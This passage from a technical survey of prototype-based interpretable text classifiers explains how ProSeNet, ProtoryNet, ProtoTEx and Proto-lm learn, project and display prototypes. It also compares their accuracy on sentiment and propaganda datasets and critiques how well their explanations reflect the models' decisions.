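The clustering term Rc draws every training text towards a prototype, and the evidence term Re draws every prototype towards a training text. They are the same as Li and colleagues' R₂ and R₁, respectively, except that they use sums instead of averages.

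The diversity term Rd is an addition. Xu, Ren and Ming (2020), in *System and Method for Interpretable Sequence and Time-Series Data Modeling*, a patent application for the same technique, report that training tends to produce near-duplicates once there are more than two or three times as many prototypes as classes. With two classes, that already happens at about half a dozen. The term penalises every pair of prototypes closer together than a threshold d_min:

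Rd = Σ max(0, d_min − ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖)², summed over all pairs i < j

With d_min = 1, the penalty is 0.36 for two prototypes 0.4 apart, 0.04 for two that are 0.8 apart, and zero for any pair at least 1 apart. Keeping prototypes apart also shortens explanations, because most inputs then have few prototypes nearby. If an input coincides with one prototype, its similarity to another at a distance of 1 is exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. At a distance of 2, the larger threshold that Xu and colleagues mention, it is exp(−4) ≈ 0.02.

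The last term, ‖W‖₁, is the sum of all the weights in the linear layer. It penalizes each weight in proportion to its size, so training drives a weight to zero unless it improves the classification enough to offset the penalty. A prototype with a nonzero weight for only one class is easier to describe than one that supports both.

The best balance among these terms depends on the data. For proteins, Xu and colleagues set λc to 0, which removes the clustering term.

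### Projection

The evidence term brings a prototype near some training texts but does not place it on one of them. Computing this term exactly requires comparing every prototype with the whole training set at every step, so Xu and colleagues allow it to be computed on only the current batch, the small group of texts used in one training step. In the protein experiment, a batch contained 64 sequences. The prototype moves towards the closest of those, and at the next step probably towards a different one.

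ProSeNet therefore stops every four epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and applies

pᵢ ← argmin ‖e − pᵢ‖₂, with the minimum taken over all e in r(X)

where r(X) is the set of embeddings of all the training texts. Each prototype thus becomes a copy of the nearest embedding, and ordinary training resumes. It changes both the prototypes and the encoder, so by the next projection a prototype may have moved off its text and may end up on another. The interval of four epochs keeps the cost of the searches down.

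Projection gives the prototype a readable text, but it also changes the classifier. Suppose a prototype with a weight of 2.1 lies at a squared distance of 0.37 from the pizza review, and the training text nearest the prototype lies at 0.60 from the review. Before projection, the prototype contributes 0.69 × 2.1 = 1.45 to "negative". Afterwards, its similarity to the review falls to exp(−0.60) ≈ 0.55, and it contributes 1.15. The displayed text now affects the decision because the classifier compares the review with that text's embedding, at least until the encoder changes.

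The change depends on how far projection moves the prototype, which is the mapping gap. Because exp(−d²) never changes faster than about 0.86 per unit of distance, moving a prototype by a distance g changes its similarity to any input by at most 0.86g. If a prototype with a weight of 2.1 moves by 0.1, the class total changes by at most about 0.18. Shifts in many prototypes can add up, though, and only testing the classifier after projection shows whether any labels have changed.

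Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced this technique for image recognition in *This Looks Like That*. Their network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of a photograph with prototypical parts such as the head of a sparrow. They mention that Ming and colleagues drew on an early version of their work. ProtoPNet assigns each prototype to a class and projects it only onto image patches from that class. ProSeNet's formula has no such restriction, so a prototype with a high weight towards "negative" could be projected onto a review that its writer rated favourably. That example would puzzle the reader, although the arithmetic would be correct.

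Chen and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged. The prototypes must move only a little, and the total for the winning class must lead the runner-up by at least

2m′ · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

where m′ is the number of prototypes per class and δ, a number between 0 and 1, limits the permitted movement. The product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2. With ten prototypes per class, as in their experiments, the required lead is therefore more than 13.8 for any δ, so the guarantee covers only predictions made by a wide margin. It does not carry over to ProSeNet, because the proof assumes a different similarity function and weights of exactly 1 or 0.

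Ley and colleagues kept versions of the clustering and evidence terms in their prototype language models but left out projection. A prototype for next-word prediction should represent the whole range of words that could follow, and any one context in the training data is followed by a single word. The prototypes still stayed close to real contexts, with cosine similarities to the nearest ones averaging roughly 0.94 to 1.00. The objection to projection applies less to ProSeNet, since a review in a sentiment dataset has just one label.

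### Simplification to a fragment

A complete review usually contains words that have no bearing on its label. ProSeNet can therefore project a prototype onto part of a text:

pᵢ ← r(seqᵢ), where seqᵢ = argmin ‖r(seq) − pᵢ‖₂ over all seq in sub(X)

Here sub(X) contains every sequence you can get by deleting words from a training text and keeping the rest in order. A text of 25 words has 2²⁵ such sequences, or about 34 million, and the training set contains tens of thousands of texts, so embedding every sequence is infeasible.

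Ming and colleagues use beam search, which follows only a few promising candidates at a time, here three. The program first finds the three whole texts whose embeddings are closest to the prototype. It then tries every one-word deletion from each text, embeds the results and keeps the three sequences closest to the prototype. It repeats this until no deletion improves the match, and the closest sequence it has found becomes the prototype. Three texts of 25 words have 75 one-word deletions in the first round, and even a search that continued down to the last word would embed fewer than 1,000 fragments. But the program may miss a closer fragment that it could reach only through a more distant one.

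Since the search starts from the closest whole texts and looks for something closer, the fragment it returns is never further from the prototype than the best whole text. Simplification therefore disturbs the classifier's vectors less than plain projection does, but it can produce wording that nobody wrote. One of the prototypes that Ming and colleagues print keeps the words "PIZZA IS GOOD BUT WO N'T SLOW NOT". (The software splits "won't" in two.) A reader can guess that the reviewer liked the pizza and disliked the service, but "slow not" could as easily mean that the service was quick. The search measures only the distance between embeddings, not grammar, so it can delete a "not" or the word that the "not" belongs to.

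The same procedure makes more sense for fault codes than for sentences, which depend more heavily on their small words. If a car's history contains a code that is irrelevant to a later engine fault, deleting it leaves a shorter history that a mechanic can still read.

Ming and colleagues restore the grammar of a shortened prototype by printing the whole review with the retained words in capitals. But the reader then sees words that the program removed before it computed the prototype's vector.

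On the Yelp reviews, simplification reduced the average length of the prototypes from 20.1 words to 15.1, with no significant change in accuracy. This does not show that readers can understand the prototypes as well without the removed words.

### Accuracy, length and the number of prototypes

For the sentiment task, Ming and colleagues (2019) used about 106,000 restaurant reviews and counted three or more stars as positive. ProSeNet reached an accuracy of 95.5%, only slightly below the 95.6% of an LSTM without prototypes. But all the reviews were shorter than 25 words, a limit they chose because people find short texts easier to read and compare.

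Hong, Wang and Baek later used ProSeNet, without the limit, as a baseline for their own system in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectories* (2023). The last two columns split ProSeNet's results by review length.

| Dataset | Reviews under 25 words | LSTM | ProSeNet | ProSeNet, under 25 words | ProSeNet, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.17% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% |
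| Amazon | 6.02% | 88.4% | 87.5% | 90.8% | 87.3% |
| Yelp | 8.85% | 95.2% | 93.2% | 94.3% | 93.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 65.52% | 87.7% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| Hotels | 2.11% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 100.0% | 92.8% |
| Steam (games) | 23.75% | 86.4% | 83.4% | 79.1% | 84.8% |

ProSeNet was less accurate than the LSTM on all six datasets, by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points. On Yelp the difference was 2.0 points, whereas Ming and colleagues had found 0.1. Hong and colleagues argue that the gap arises because a single prototype for a whole document loses information when the document is long. The last two columns only partly support this, since longer reviews were harder on five datasets, but only by 1.2 points on Yelp, and were easier on Steam. Some of the difference may instead come from how carefully each team tuned the model.

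Their other, stronger objection to long texts concerns the reader. They imagine a ten-sentence review that complains about the wait, praises the food, complains about a rude waiter and concludes that the meal wasn't worth the money. ProSeNet would compare the whole review with other whole reviews, which also discuss several things at once. A similarity of 0.69 between two such reviews may be exact, but a reader could not tell which sentences it came from.

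An LSTM was also no longer a demanding standard by 2023. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached 96.7% on the same Yelp data. On consumer complaints sorted into four classes, it scored 96.7%, compared with 87.8% for ProSeNet. Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning*, report 96.2% on Yelp for a newer prototype model, ProtoLens, so using prototypes does not in itself limit a model to ProSeNet's accuracy. Their ProSeNet scores match those of Hong and colleagues on all five datasets that the two papers share, so they are probably reprinted from the earlier paper and shouldn't count as a second test.

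The designer chooses the number of prototypes before training. Ming and colleagues began with 100 for the two-class Yelp task and 200 for predicting the exact number of stars. Choosing too many produces duplicates, which the diversity term is meant to prevent, and prototypes that have little effect on predictions, which the designer can delete after training. For heartbeats, Xu and colleagues started with 30 and removed every prototype whose largest weight was less than a tenth of the largest weight in the model, which left 23.

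Hong and colleagues object that ProSeNet needs hundreds of prototypes for reliable performance and that users cannot take in so many. The number matters less for understanding a single prediction, where only nearby prototypes contribute much, than for reviewing the whole model. At 15.1 words each, 100 prototypes come to about 1,500 words, or six minutes' reading at 240 words a minute, and 200 take twice as long. Reading them all is tedious but possible, though judging whether each prototype's weight is justified would take much longer.

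### Editing the prototypes

The set of prototypes is small enough to read, so people can also change it, which is why Ming and colleagues call the model "steerable" as well as interpretable. A user who knows the subject but not the mathematics can delete a prototype, revise its wording or add a new one, for example "food is good" for a typical positive remark. The new wording does not have to occur in the training set.

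Deleting the prototype "service is really slow" would immediately lower the pizza review's total for "negative" from 1.78 to 1.45. The program then fine-tunes the model, continuing to train it on the same data so that the encoder and the remaining weights can adapt. The training reviews that produced the deleted prototype are still in that data and continue to shape the encoder. Removing an entry from a kNN classifier's index has the same limitation.

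During this fine-tuning the procedure for setting prototypes runs in the opposite direction. In ordinary training the program first learns a vector and then looks for a text to match it. After an edit the texts are fixed, and at every step the program sets

pᵢ = r(seqᵢ)

using the latest version of the encoder. It skips projection, which is now unnecessary, because each vector is by definition the embedding of the words on display. The user can inspect the result and make further changes. *ProtoSteer*, a follow-up from the same group, offers a visual interface for this work, so that experts in a field can do it without going through the model's developers.

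Ming and colleagues revised their Yelp prototypes in this way with feedback from a user study, and the model became easier to interpret without losing accuracy. However, an edit only lets the user choose the words. Training still determines where the encoder places them and what weight they receive. If "food is good" does not help to classify the training reviews, the sparsity term can push its weight to almost zero, leaving the new prototype on the list without affecting any decision.

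## ProtoryNet: one prototype for each sentence of a document

Hong and colleagues criticized ProSeNet because a long review whose tone changes may not resemble any single earlier review. Their system, ProtoryNet, matches each sentence of a review to one learned prototype. An LSTM then processes the resulting sequence, which they call a prototype trajectory, to classify the review. To support matching by sentence, they cite linguists who regard the sentence as the smallest unit with which someone can perform a complete action.

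### From sentences to a sequence of prototypes

The program splits a review at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. A pretrained encoder, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each sentence into an embedding of 512 numbers. The similarity between sentence t, with embedding eₜ, and prototype pₖ is

sₜₖ = exp(−‖eₜ − pₖ‖ / 10)

ProtoryNet does not square the distance, and dividing it by 10 makes the similarity fall much more slowly than in ProSeNet. At a distance of 1, the similarity is 0.90, compared with 0.37 in ProSeNet. At a distance of 2, it is 0.82, compared with 0.02.

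If a review has four sentences and there are 200 prototypes, ProtoryNet computes 800 similarities, with one row for each sentence. It keeps the largest similarity in each row and sets the rest to zero. The prototype with the largest similarity is the sentence's active prototype.

Training relies on calculating how the output changes when a parameter moves slightly, and picking the largest similarity in each row outright would interrupt this. ProtoryNet therefore multiplies each row by a million, applies softmax and uses the result to weight the original similarities. If the two best similarities are 0.90 and 0.89, they differ by 10,000 after the multiplication, and softmax gives the first practically all the weight. Accuracy on six datasets was 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points lower with this method than with a version that kept all the similarities.

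The LSTM takes in one row per sentence, and a few ordinary layers turn its final state into a prediction. Each row records only which prototype is closest to the sentence and how close it is, so two sentences with the same closest prototype and the same similarity are interchangeable to the rest of the network. The case that the prototypes are part of the decision is therefore stronger than in ProSeNet, where many small similarities that the reader never sees can add up to affect the prediction.

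### Training and pruning

Before training, the program embeds every training sentence and clusters the embeddings with the k-medoids algorithm. The centre of each cluster is its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. The k-means algorithm instead uses the average, which usually isn't the embedding of any sentence. The medoids become the first prototypes, so each prototype starts at the embedding of a real sentence, with a mapping gap of zero. Training then moves the prototypes, and every ten epochs the program projects them back onto training sentences, much as ProSeNet does with whole reviews.

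The loss has three parts: the squared error of the predictions, a prototypicality term and a diversity term. The prototypicality term is the average distance from a training sentence to its closest prototype:

L_proto = (1/M) Σₜ minₖ ‖eₜ − pₖ‖, summed over all M training sentences

ProtoryNet's training loss includes ProSeNet's clustering term, applied to sentences and with distances that are not squared. Hong and colleagues found that without this term, the prototypes drifted away from the sentences they were meant to represent. ProtoryNet has no equivalent of ProSeNet's evidence term, which draws every prototype towards some training text.

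The diversity term depends on d_min, the distance between the two closest prototypes:

L_div = σ(δ − d_min), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The constant δ is the smallest separation the designer wants, here 1. With the settings Hong and colleagues use, the term falls gradually, from 0.73 when two prototypes coincide to 0.50 at a distance of 1 and 0.27 at a distance of 2. It therefore keeps pushing the closest pair apart beyond the chosen separation, although they describe it as falling to zero once the prototypes are far enough apart. The push is weak because the term has a weight of at most 0.1 in the main experiments. On hotel reviews, accuracy stayed high across a wide range of weights for both terms.

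Training starts with 200 prototypes, but many go unused. On Amazon product reviews, 92 of the 200 were not active for any sentence in the validation set (texts held back for such checks), while the most used one was active for more than 40% of the sentences. Hong and colleagues suspect that the diversity term pushes surplus prototypes away from the data. Keeping only the closest prototype for each sentence probably contributes too, because a prototype that is never the closest affects neither the predictions nor the prototypicality term, so almost nothing in training moves it back toward the data.

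Pruning removes the prototypes that are active for less than a chosen share of validation sentences. The program then freezes the encoder and the remaining prototypes, trains a new LSTM and output layers, and then looks up the sentences to display. On the Amazon reviews, a threshold of 0.5% left 14 prototypes, and accuracy stayed at 91.8%. Starting from 100 or 400 prototypes gave similar curves. Across the six datasets, between 7 and 23 prototypes were enough to match the accuracy of the full 200.

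A reader can check a list that short in a minute or two, whereas ProSeNet may need hundreds of prototypes. But with fewer prototypes, each one has to represent a greater variety of sentences. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence then lies further from its closest prototype, which makes the resemblance harder for people to see.

### Two restaurant reviews

The pruned model for Yelp has 15 prototypes. To give each a sentiment score, the program runs it through the trained network as if it were a complete review. A score near 1 means positive and a score near 0 means negative. These are seven of the 15:

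| No. | Displayed text | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I love this place" | 0.972 |
| 4 | "The steak was cooked perfectly and the crabcake was a good size" | 0.962 |
| 6 | An aunt insists on lunch at Uno's Pizzeria & Grill because the food was delicious (paraphrased) | 0.603 |
| 9 | Someone spending "that kind of money" would go elsewhere for good service (partly paraphrased) | 0.028 |
| 10 | Staff bring the food at last and leave it without requesting payment (paraphrased) | 0.027 |
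| 14 | "I won't be going back" | 0.011 |
| 15 | "Food was terrible" | 0.011 |

Thirteen of the 15 scores are above 0.94 or below 0.08, so the list has hardly anything to offer for a lukewarm sentence.

One negative review in the paper has four sentences. The first, "I used to LOVE this place", activates prototype 1. The second says that the service was terrible and activates prototype 15, which is about terrible food. The third complains about a slow waitress who put her finger in the food and activates prototype 10. The last, "I won't be coming back", activates prototype 14, which is nearly identical to it. The LSTM receives the sequence 1, 15, 10, 14, and the reader sees scores of 0.972, 0.011, 0.027 and 0.011. The score drops after the first sentence, where the review turns negative. A single prototype for the whole document could not have shown where this happened.

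The individual matches are less exact than the curve suggests. "I love this place" leaves out "used to", which signals a coming complaint in the original sentence. The second match has the right tone but the wrong subject. Neither mismatch does any harm here, because the later sentences determine the classification.

A positive review from the same paper contains a worse match. The customer praises the place, service, atmosphere and food, then writes, "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it." The closest prototype is number 9, the complaint about money and service, with a score of 0.028. Both sentences are about paying a lot, but one customer thinks the meal was worth it and the other would rather eat elsewhere. Hong and colleagues present the dip in the curve as useful because the restaurant can learn from it that its prices may be a little high. The customer does concede that, but the sentence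 scores almost as low as "Food was terrible", and a manager who looked only at the curve would conclude that the customer was angry.

The model still labels the review positive because the other three sentences activate prototypes 1, 4 and 1. If the customer had written only the sentence about the price, the LSTM would have received just prototype 9 and a similarity. Because similarity falls so slowly with distance, this input would have been almost the same as for the complaint, and the model would probably have labeled the review negative.

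In *ProtoLens*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, Wei and Zhu (2025) argue that a sentence is too coarse a unit when it expresses mixed feelings, such as praise for a film's visuals followed by "but the plot was too predictable". Their model learns which span of words to compare with each prototype. Cutting sentences at punctuation, as *ProtoSiTex* does, would not help with the sentence about the pricey meal, because its only comma comes after "Yes".

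Hong and colleagues name the quality of the embeddings as a limitation, since two sentences can have similar embeddings but different meanings. They also note that the similarity score is not explained, so a reader can see that the price sentence activated prototype 9 but not why.

### Accuracy on short and long reviews

Hong and colleagues trained two versions of ProtoryNet. In one, training also updates the encoder's roughly 256 million parameters (fine-tuning). In the other, those parameters stay frozen and training updates only the remaining 68,000 or so. The results below are from 2023, and the prototype counts are for the fine-tuned version.

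| Dataset | DistilBERT | ProtoryNet, fine-tuned | ProtoryNet, frozen encoder | ProSeNet | Prototypes after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.1% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 8 |
| Amazon | 94.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 14 |
| Yelp | 96.7% | 96.2% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 15 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 90.3% | 88.1% | 77.1% | 86.9% | 23 |
| Hotels | 97.6% | 96.1% | 94.9% | 93.0% | 7 |
| Steam (games) | 95.5% | 92.4% | 87.6% | 83.4% | 17 |

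The fine-tuned version of ProtoryNet was more accurate than ProSeNet on every dataset, by 1.2 to 9.0 percentage points, and less accurate than DistilBERT by an average of 1.9 points. It was also more accurate than ProSeNet on two tasks with four classes each, scoring 99.1% against 98.4% on encyclopedia entries and 92.7% against 87.8% on consumer complaints.

It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from working with sentences, because ProtoryNet has a large pretrained encoder and ProSeNet a small LSTM, and Hong and colleagues did not test ProSeNet with the larger encoder. In the newer comparison in *ProtoSiTex*, ProtoryNet reached 88.2% on IMDB and ProSeNet 86.7%, but ProtoTEx, which compares whole texts as ProSeNet does but has a pretrained encoder, reached 92.4%. The ProtoSiTex model scored 96.6%, about the same as the ordinary classifier RoBERTa-Large (96.3%). The encoder therefore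 seems to matter more for accuracy than how much text each prototype represents.

Hong and colleagues split the results for the version with the frozen encoder by length to see where sentence prototypes help. The lead over ProSeNet is in percentage points, and negative values mean ProSeNet was better.

| Dataset | ProtoryNet, under 25 words | Lead over ProSeNet | ProtoryNet, longer reviews | Lead over ProSeNet |
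|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 86.8% | 0.0 | 87.1% | +0.8 |
| Amazon | 84.3% | −6.5 | 89.3% | +2.0 |
| Yelp | 86.3% | −8.0 | 94.9% | +1.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 75.1% | −12.4 | 80.9% | −5.0 |
| Hotels | 100.0% | 0.0 | 94.9% | +2.1 |
| Steam | 86.0% | +6.9 | 88.1% | +3.3 |

On short reviews, ProSeNet beat ProtoryNet on three of the six datasets and tied on two. The ties mean little because short reviews make up only 0.17% of IMDB, or about 43 of its 25,000 test reviews, and only about 95 of all 4,508 hotel reviews. On longer reviews, ProtoryNet was ahead on five datasets, by 0.8 to 3.3 points.

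The design would lead one to expect roughly this result. ProSeNet can combine several prototypes to judge a one-sentence review, whereas ProtoryNet has only one prototype and one similarity. A poor match matters less when a review has more sentences. The Rotten Tomatoes results fit this explanation less well. Hong and colleagues attribute ProtoryNet's poor result there to the high share of short reviews (66%), but it was also 5 points behind on the longer ones.

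Readers of later papers can easily confuse the two versions. Wei and Zhu report that ProtoLens beats ProtoryNet by 2.1 points on Yelp and 3.2 on IMDB, but they use ProtoryNet's frozen-encoder scores. Compared with the fine-tuned scores, ProtoLens ties on Yelp, at 96.2%, and is 1.1 points behind on IMDB.

### What happens inside the LSTM

The sentiment scores are calculated after training, for display, and play no part in classification, so the curve they form can be mistaken for the reasoning behind the decision. During classification, the LSTM receives only the active prototypes and their similarities, and combines them through gates and hidden states that readers can't follow. Unlike ProSeNet, ProtoryNet displays no weights, so readers can't tell from the display how much the price sentence counted against the restaurant.

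Hong and colleagues tested how well the scores alone could classify reviews by replacing the LSTM with three simpler models. The first averages the scores of a review's active prototypes and compares the result with a threshold. The other two, logistic regression and a decision tree, take the scores in order. They need inputs of a fixed length, so the program cuts longer reviews to ten sentences and pads shorter ones with the review's average score.

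| Dataset | Average score | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Full ProtoryNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 60.2% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 91.4% |
| Amazon | 55.9% | 80.8% | 87.8% | 91.8% |
| Yelp | 80.2% | 82.5% | 92.3% | 96.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 50.1% | 67.1% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Hotels | 89.6% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Steam | 77.1% | 81.5% | 79.0% | 92.4% |

On Yelp, averaging has an error rate of 19.8%, about five times the full model's 3.8%, and the decision tree makes twice as many errors as the full model. A classifier that counts words and ignores their order reached 90.8% accuracy on the same data, compared with 80.2% for averaging. So the displayed sentences and scores leave out much of what the model uses.

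Hong and colleagues conclude that a sentiment's position in the review matters as well as its strength. Position may well matter, but the experiment changes several things at once. The decision tree receives the first ten scores with their positions and still performs worse. Its input doesn't include which prototype produced each score, so it cannot distinguish "I won't be going back" from "Food was terrible", which both score 0.011. The input also omits the similarities and everything after the tenth sentence.

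The results for averaging are especially hard to interpret. On Rotten Tomatoes, averaging was right only 50.1% of the time, although two thirds of the reviews have fewer than 25 words and many presumably have only one sentence. In a one-sentence review, averaging discards no information about sentence order, and the average is the network's own score for the active prototype. Either the similarities carry more information than the display implies, or the threshold was badly chosen.

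Shuffling the sentences of each review and measuring the loss in accuracy would directly test how much their position matters. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *ProtoSemImage*, did this with a different and much weaker prototype model. On Amazon reviews, shuffling changed accuracy by 0.3 points, which they call inconclusive because the labels there do not depend on order. On documents they built so that only sentence order determined the label, shuffling lowered accuracy by 43.0 points. So a model that can use sentence order may still gain almost nothing from it on ordinary reviews. Whether this holds for ProtoryNet is an open question.

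Hong and colleagues could not do without the LSTM, so they tried to explain it afterwards, although ProtoryNet was meant to need no post hoc explanation. They used the method from *AdaAX* (Hong, Segre and Wang, 2022), which summarises a recurrent network as a finite automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows. Here each arrow is a prototype, and following the arrows for a review's sentences leads to a label. The automaton for positive Yelp reviews was correct for 91.4% of reviews and does not explain the rest.

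The automaton does help diagnose errors. In a two-sentence review, one customer found the shrimp boil under-seasoned but the service and atmosphere "great in general", and gave a negative rating. The first sentence activates a prototype about overcooked burgers (0.019), and the second activates "I love this place" (0.972). In the automaton, a bad start followed by "I love this place" leads to "positive", which explains the wrong prediction.

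Short verbal summaries of the automaton are less reliable. Hong and colleagues say their two positive examples match the automaton because they begin with prototype 3 (a "yummy" lunch) or prototype 1. But the review that begins "I used to LOVE this place" also starts with prototype 1, and the model labels it negative.

Other designs avoid the problem by dropping the LSTM. ProtoSurE, which Wei and colleagues trained to imitate a large language model, adds up a separate score for each sentence. In their example of a hotel review, the main contributions to "positive" are 0.87 from a sentence about the clean room, 0.70 from one about the staff and 0.45 from one about breakfast, for a total of 2.02. The reader can see how much each sentence counted, but the order of the sentences doesn't affect the total.

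ProtoLens matches the accuracy of the fine-tuned ProtoryNet on Yelp. It feeds its similarities into logistic regression, whose weights a reader can inspect. A prototype model with a different encoder and finer units of text could therefore reach that accuracy without an LSTM.

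## ProtoTEx and later models that label learned vectors with training texts

ProSeNet and ProtoryNet move each prototype to the vector of a training text every few epochs, so the classifier uses the vector of the text that is displayed. ProtoTEx keeps its prototypes as learned and explains a decision by labelling a prototype with the closest training sentence. Replacing that label with another sentence after training would not change any prediction. Most later prototype models for text also use nearest-text labelling, although several of the papers call it "projection", which usually means moving the vector.

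### How ProtoTEx reaches a decision

Das and colleagues built ProtoTEx to detect propaganda in news sentences. Its encoder is the large version of BART, a language model trained to restore damaged text, and it has 20 prototypes. As in the network of Li and colleagues, a linear layer computes each class's total as a weighted sum of the squared distances from the input to the prototypes. A linear layer usually also adds a constant, called a bias, to each total, but Das and colleagues set it to zero so that the totals depend only on the distances to the prototypes.

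The weights multiply distances, so a negative weight means that a prototype supports a class, whereas in ProSeNet a positive weight does. Suppose a prototype has a weight of −0.5 for "propaganda". It subtracts 0.5 from the propaganda total of a sentence at a squared distance of 1, and 4.5 from that of a sentence at 9, so closer sentences keep a higher total. With a weight of +0.5, the total would increase with distance from the prototype.

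The training penalties L_p1 and L_p2 are the R₁ and R₂ of Li and colleagues. L_p1 draws each prototype towards a training text, and L_p2 draws each training text towards a prototype. Das and colleagues changed the order of training. The program first freezes everything except the prototypes and moves them to reduce L_p1. It then freezes the prototypes and adjusts the encoder and the linear layer to reduce the classification error plus twice L_p2, so the classification error never moves a prototype directly.

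Each step also handles one class at a time. The program treats the distance between a prototype and a sentence of the other class as infinite, so a propaganda prototype can only move toward propaganda sentences. A batch contains only about ten sentences of each class, so a prototype is likely to settle among several sentences rather than exactly on one, like ProSeNet's prototypes between projections.

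### One prototype for everything that is not propaganda

Favourable and unfavourable reviews can be recognised by the praise or complaints they contain, but an ordinary news sentence counts as "not propaganda" only because it lacks loaded language, name-calling and the other propaganda techniques. Das and colleagues therefore gave 19 prototypes to propaganda and a single negative prototype to all other sentences.

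The negative prototype gives the model an example of ordinary sentences to compare against. Without it, the model could recognise them only by their distance from every kind of propaganda. Das and colleagues report that on held-out data, ordinary sentences were closest only to the negative prototype, and propaganda sentences only to the others. That can't be true of every sentence, because a classifier that picked the class of the closest prototype would then make no mistakes, and ProtoTEx makes many. The chart they base this on may use the same class-by-class distances as the training.

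The negative prototype is hard to illustrate because its nearest training text is an unremarkable sentence, which gives the reader little reason to think that the input is unremarkable too. Das and colleagues similarly argue that summarising a text to show that it is off topic provides only weak, noisy evidence.

### From the input to the displayed sentences

ProtoTEx ranks the prototypes by their distance from the input and, for each of the top five, shows the closest training sentence. One input in the paper says that a scandal "has set off a feeding frenzy" among people searching for a politician's other misdeeds. The examples shown with it include a remark that many Americans see an investigation as a "witch hunt", a rhetorical question about what the FBI expects people to think, and a sentence that attaches the words "Muslim spy ring" to a named man. All three are propaganda about investigations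 or scandals, but none is about the same politician or uses the same metaphor. The paper highlights the telling phrases, but the model does not identify them, so a user has to work out the connection alone.

ProtoTEx shows the training sentences nearest its prototypes, and these can differ a lot from the input's own nearest neighbours, which a kNN classifier would have shown. For example, if the embeddings lay on a line, the input could be at 0, a prototype at 1 and two training sentences at 2 and −0.1. The sentence at −0.1 is almost identical to the input, but ProtoTEx would display the sentence at 2 because it is 1 away from the prototype, while the other is 1.1 away.

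Each prototype always retrieves the same training sentence, so at most 20 sentences explain all the predictions. The test set has about 4,250 sentences, and with five examples for each, a displayed sentence would appear more than 1,000 times on average. The examples are therefore easy to learn and to check in advance, but a close match in wording or subject between an example and the test sentence is mostly due to chance.

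Another problem arises when the model answers "not propaganda". Only one prototype represents that answer, so at least four of the five shown must represent propaganda. The reader sees several examples of propaganda as the explanation for why a sentence is not propaganda, and nothing indicates that they are only the next closest prototypes after the one that mattered.

### Normalisation and shared sentences

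Neither L_p1 nor L_p2 stops two prototypes from approaching the same sentence, and ProtoTEx has no equivalent of ProSeNet's diversity term. For a first version of the model, Das and colleagues looked up the five training sentences nearest to each of the 20 prototypes. The 100 results contained only 17 different sentences, so some prototypes must have had the same sentence as their label, and an explanation could show one sentence twice.

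Their remedy was instance normalisation, which in its usual form subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, separately for each input. For example, distances of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With this change, 88 different sentences filled the 100 places, and almost every one belonged to only one prototype.

The pseudocode also applies the normalisation inside L_p1, which probably explains the effect. Shrinking all the distances together no longer reduces the penalty. Each prototype has to be closer to some sentence than the other prototypes are, which is impossible if two prototypes are in the same place.

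Normalisation also removes information about how close the prototypes are in absolute terms. Distances of 101, 102 and 103 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, just as distances of 1, 2 and 3 do. The linear layer's input shows which prototypes are closer than the others but not whether any of them is close, so a sentence unlike anything in the training set can get the same confident answer, with the same five examples, as a typical one.

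Showing only the five closest prototypes can also leave out much of the evidence. For example, an invented input might be at a squared distance of 4 from each of the 19 propaganda prototypes and 24 from the negative one. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation 4.36, so the normalised distances are −0.23 for each propaganda prototype and +4.36 for the negative one. If the weights towards "propaganda" are −0.5 for each propaganda prototype and +0.5 for the negative one, the 19 propaganda prototypes together add 2.18 to the total, and the negative prototype adds another 2.18. Half of the evidence then comes from the negative prototype, which is not displayed because it ranks last by closeness, and the five displayed prototypes account for 13%.

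### Results on propaganda

The dataset has 21,230 sentences from news articles, of which 35.2% contain propaganda. A model could be right about 65% of the time by labeling no sentence as propaganda, so Das and colleagues reported their 2022 results as F1 scores. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of actual cases of that class that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for both classes.

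| Classifier | F1 on propaganda | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| BERT-large | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| BART-large | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| KNN-BART | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| SimpleProtoTEx | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| ProtoTEx without normalisation | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.64 | 0.75 |

ProtoTEx matched BART-large with an ordinary output layer, so deciding through 20 prototypes did not reduce performance here. Normalisation added 0.06 to macro-F1. SimpleProtoTEx scored 0.13 lower than ProtoTEx, but it both lacks the negative prototype and trains everything at once, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two differences.

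KNN-BART, a nearest-neighbour classifier with the BART-large encoder, did considerably worse, but this doesn't show that a vote among training texts is less accurate than learned prototypes in general. Halder and colleagues lost almost no accuracy with such a vote after training their encoder to group texts by class, and Das and colleagues mention no such training for KNN-BART. Propaganda may also be harder to classify by nearest neighbours, because every example of it is close to ordinary sentences on the same topic. Any claim about the FBI, for example, has neighbours that report on the FBI without a slant.

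### Proto-lm and its thousand prototypes

Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, extended the approach to tasks with several classes and gave each class the same number of prototypes. They also added a layer that decides how much each word counts. The encoder produces a vector hₜ for every token t, a small trained layer gives the token a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights αₜ that add up to 1. The text's embedding is then

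S = Σₜ αₜ · hₜ

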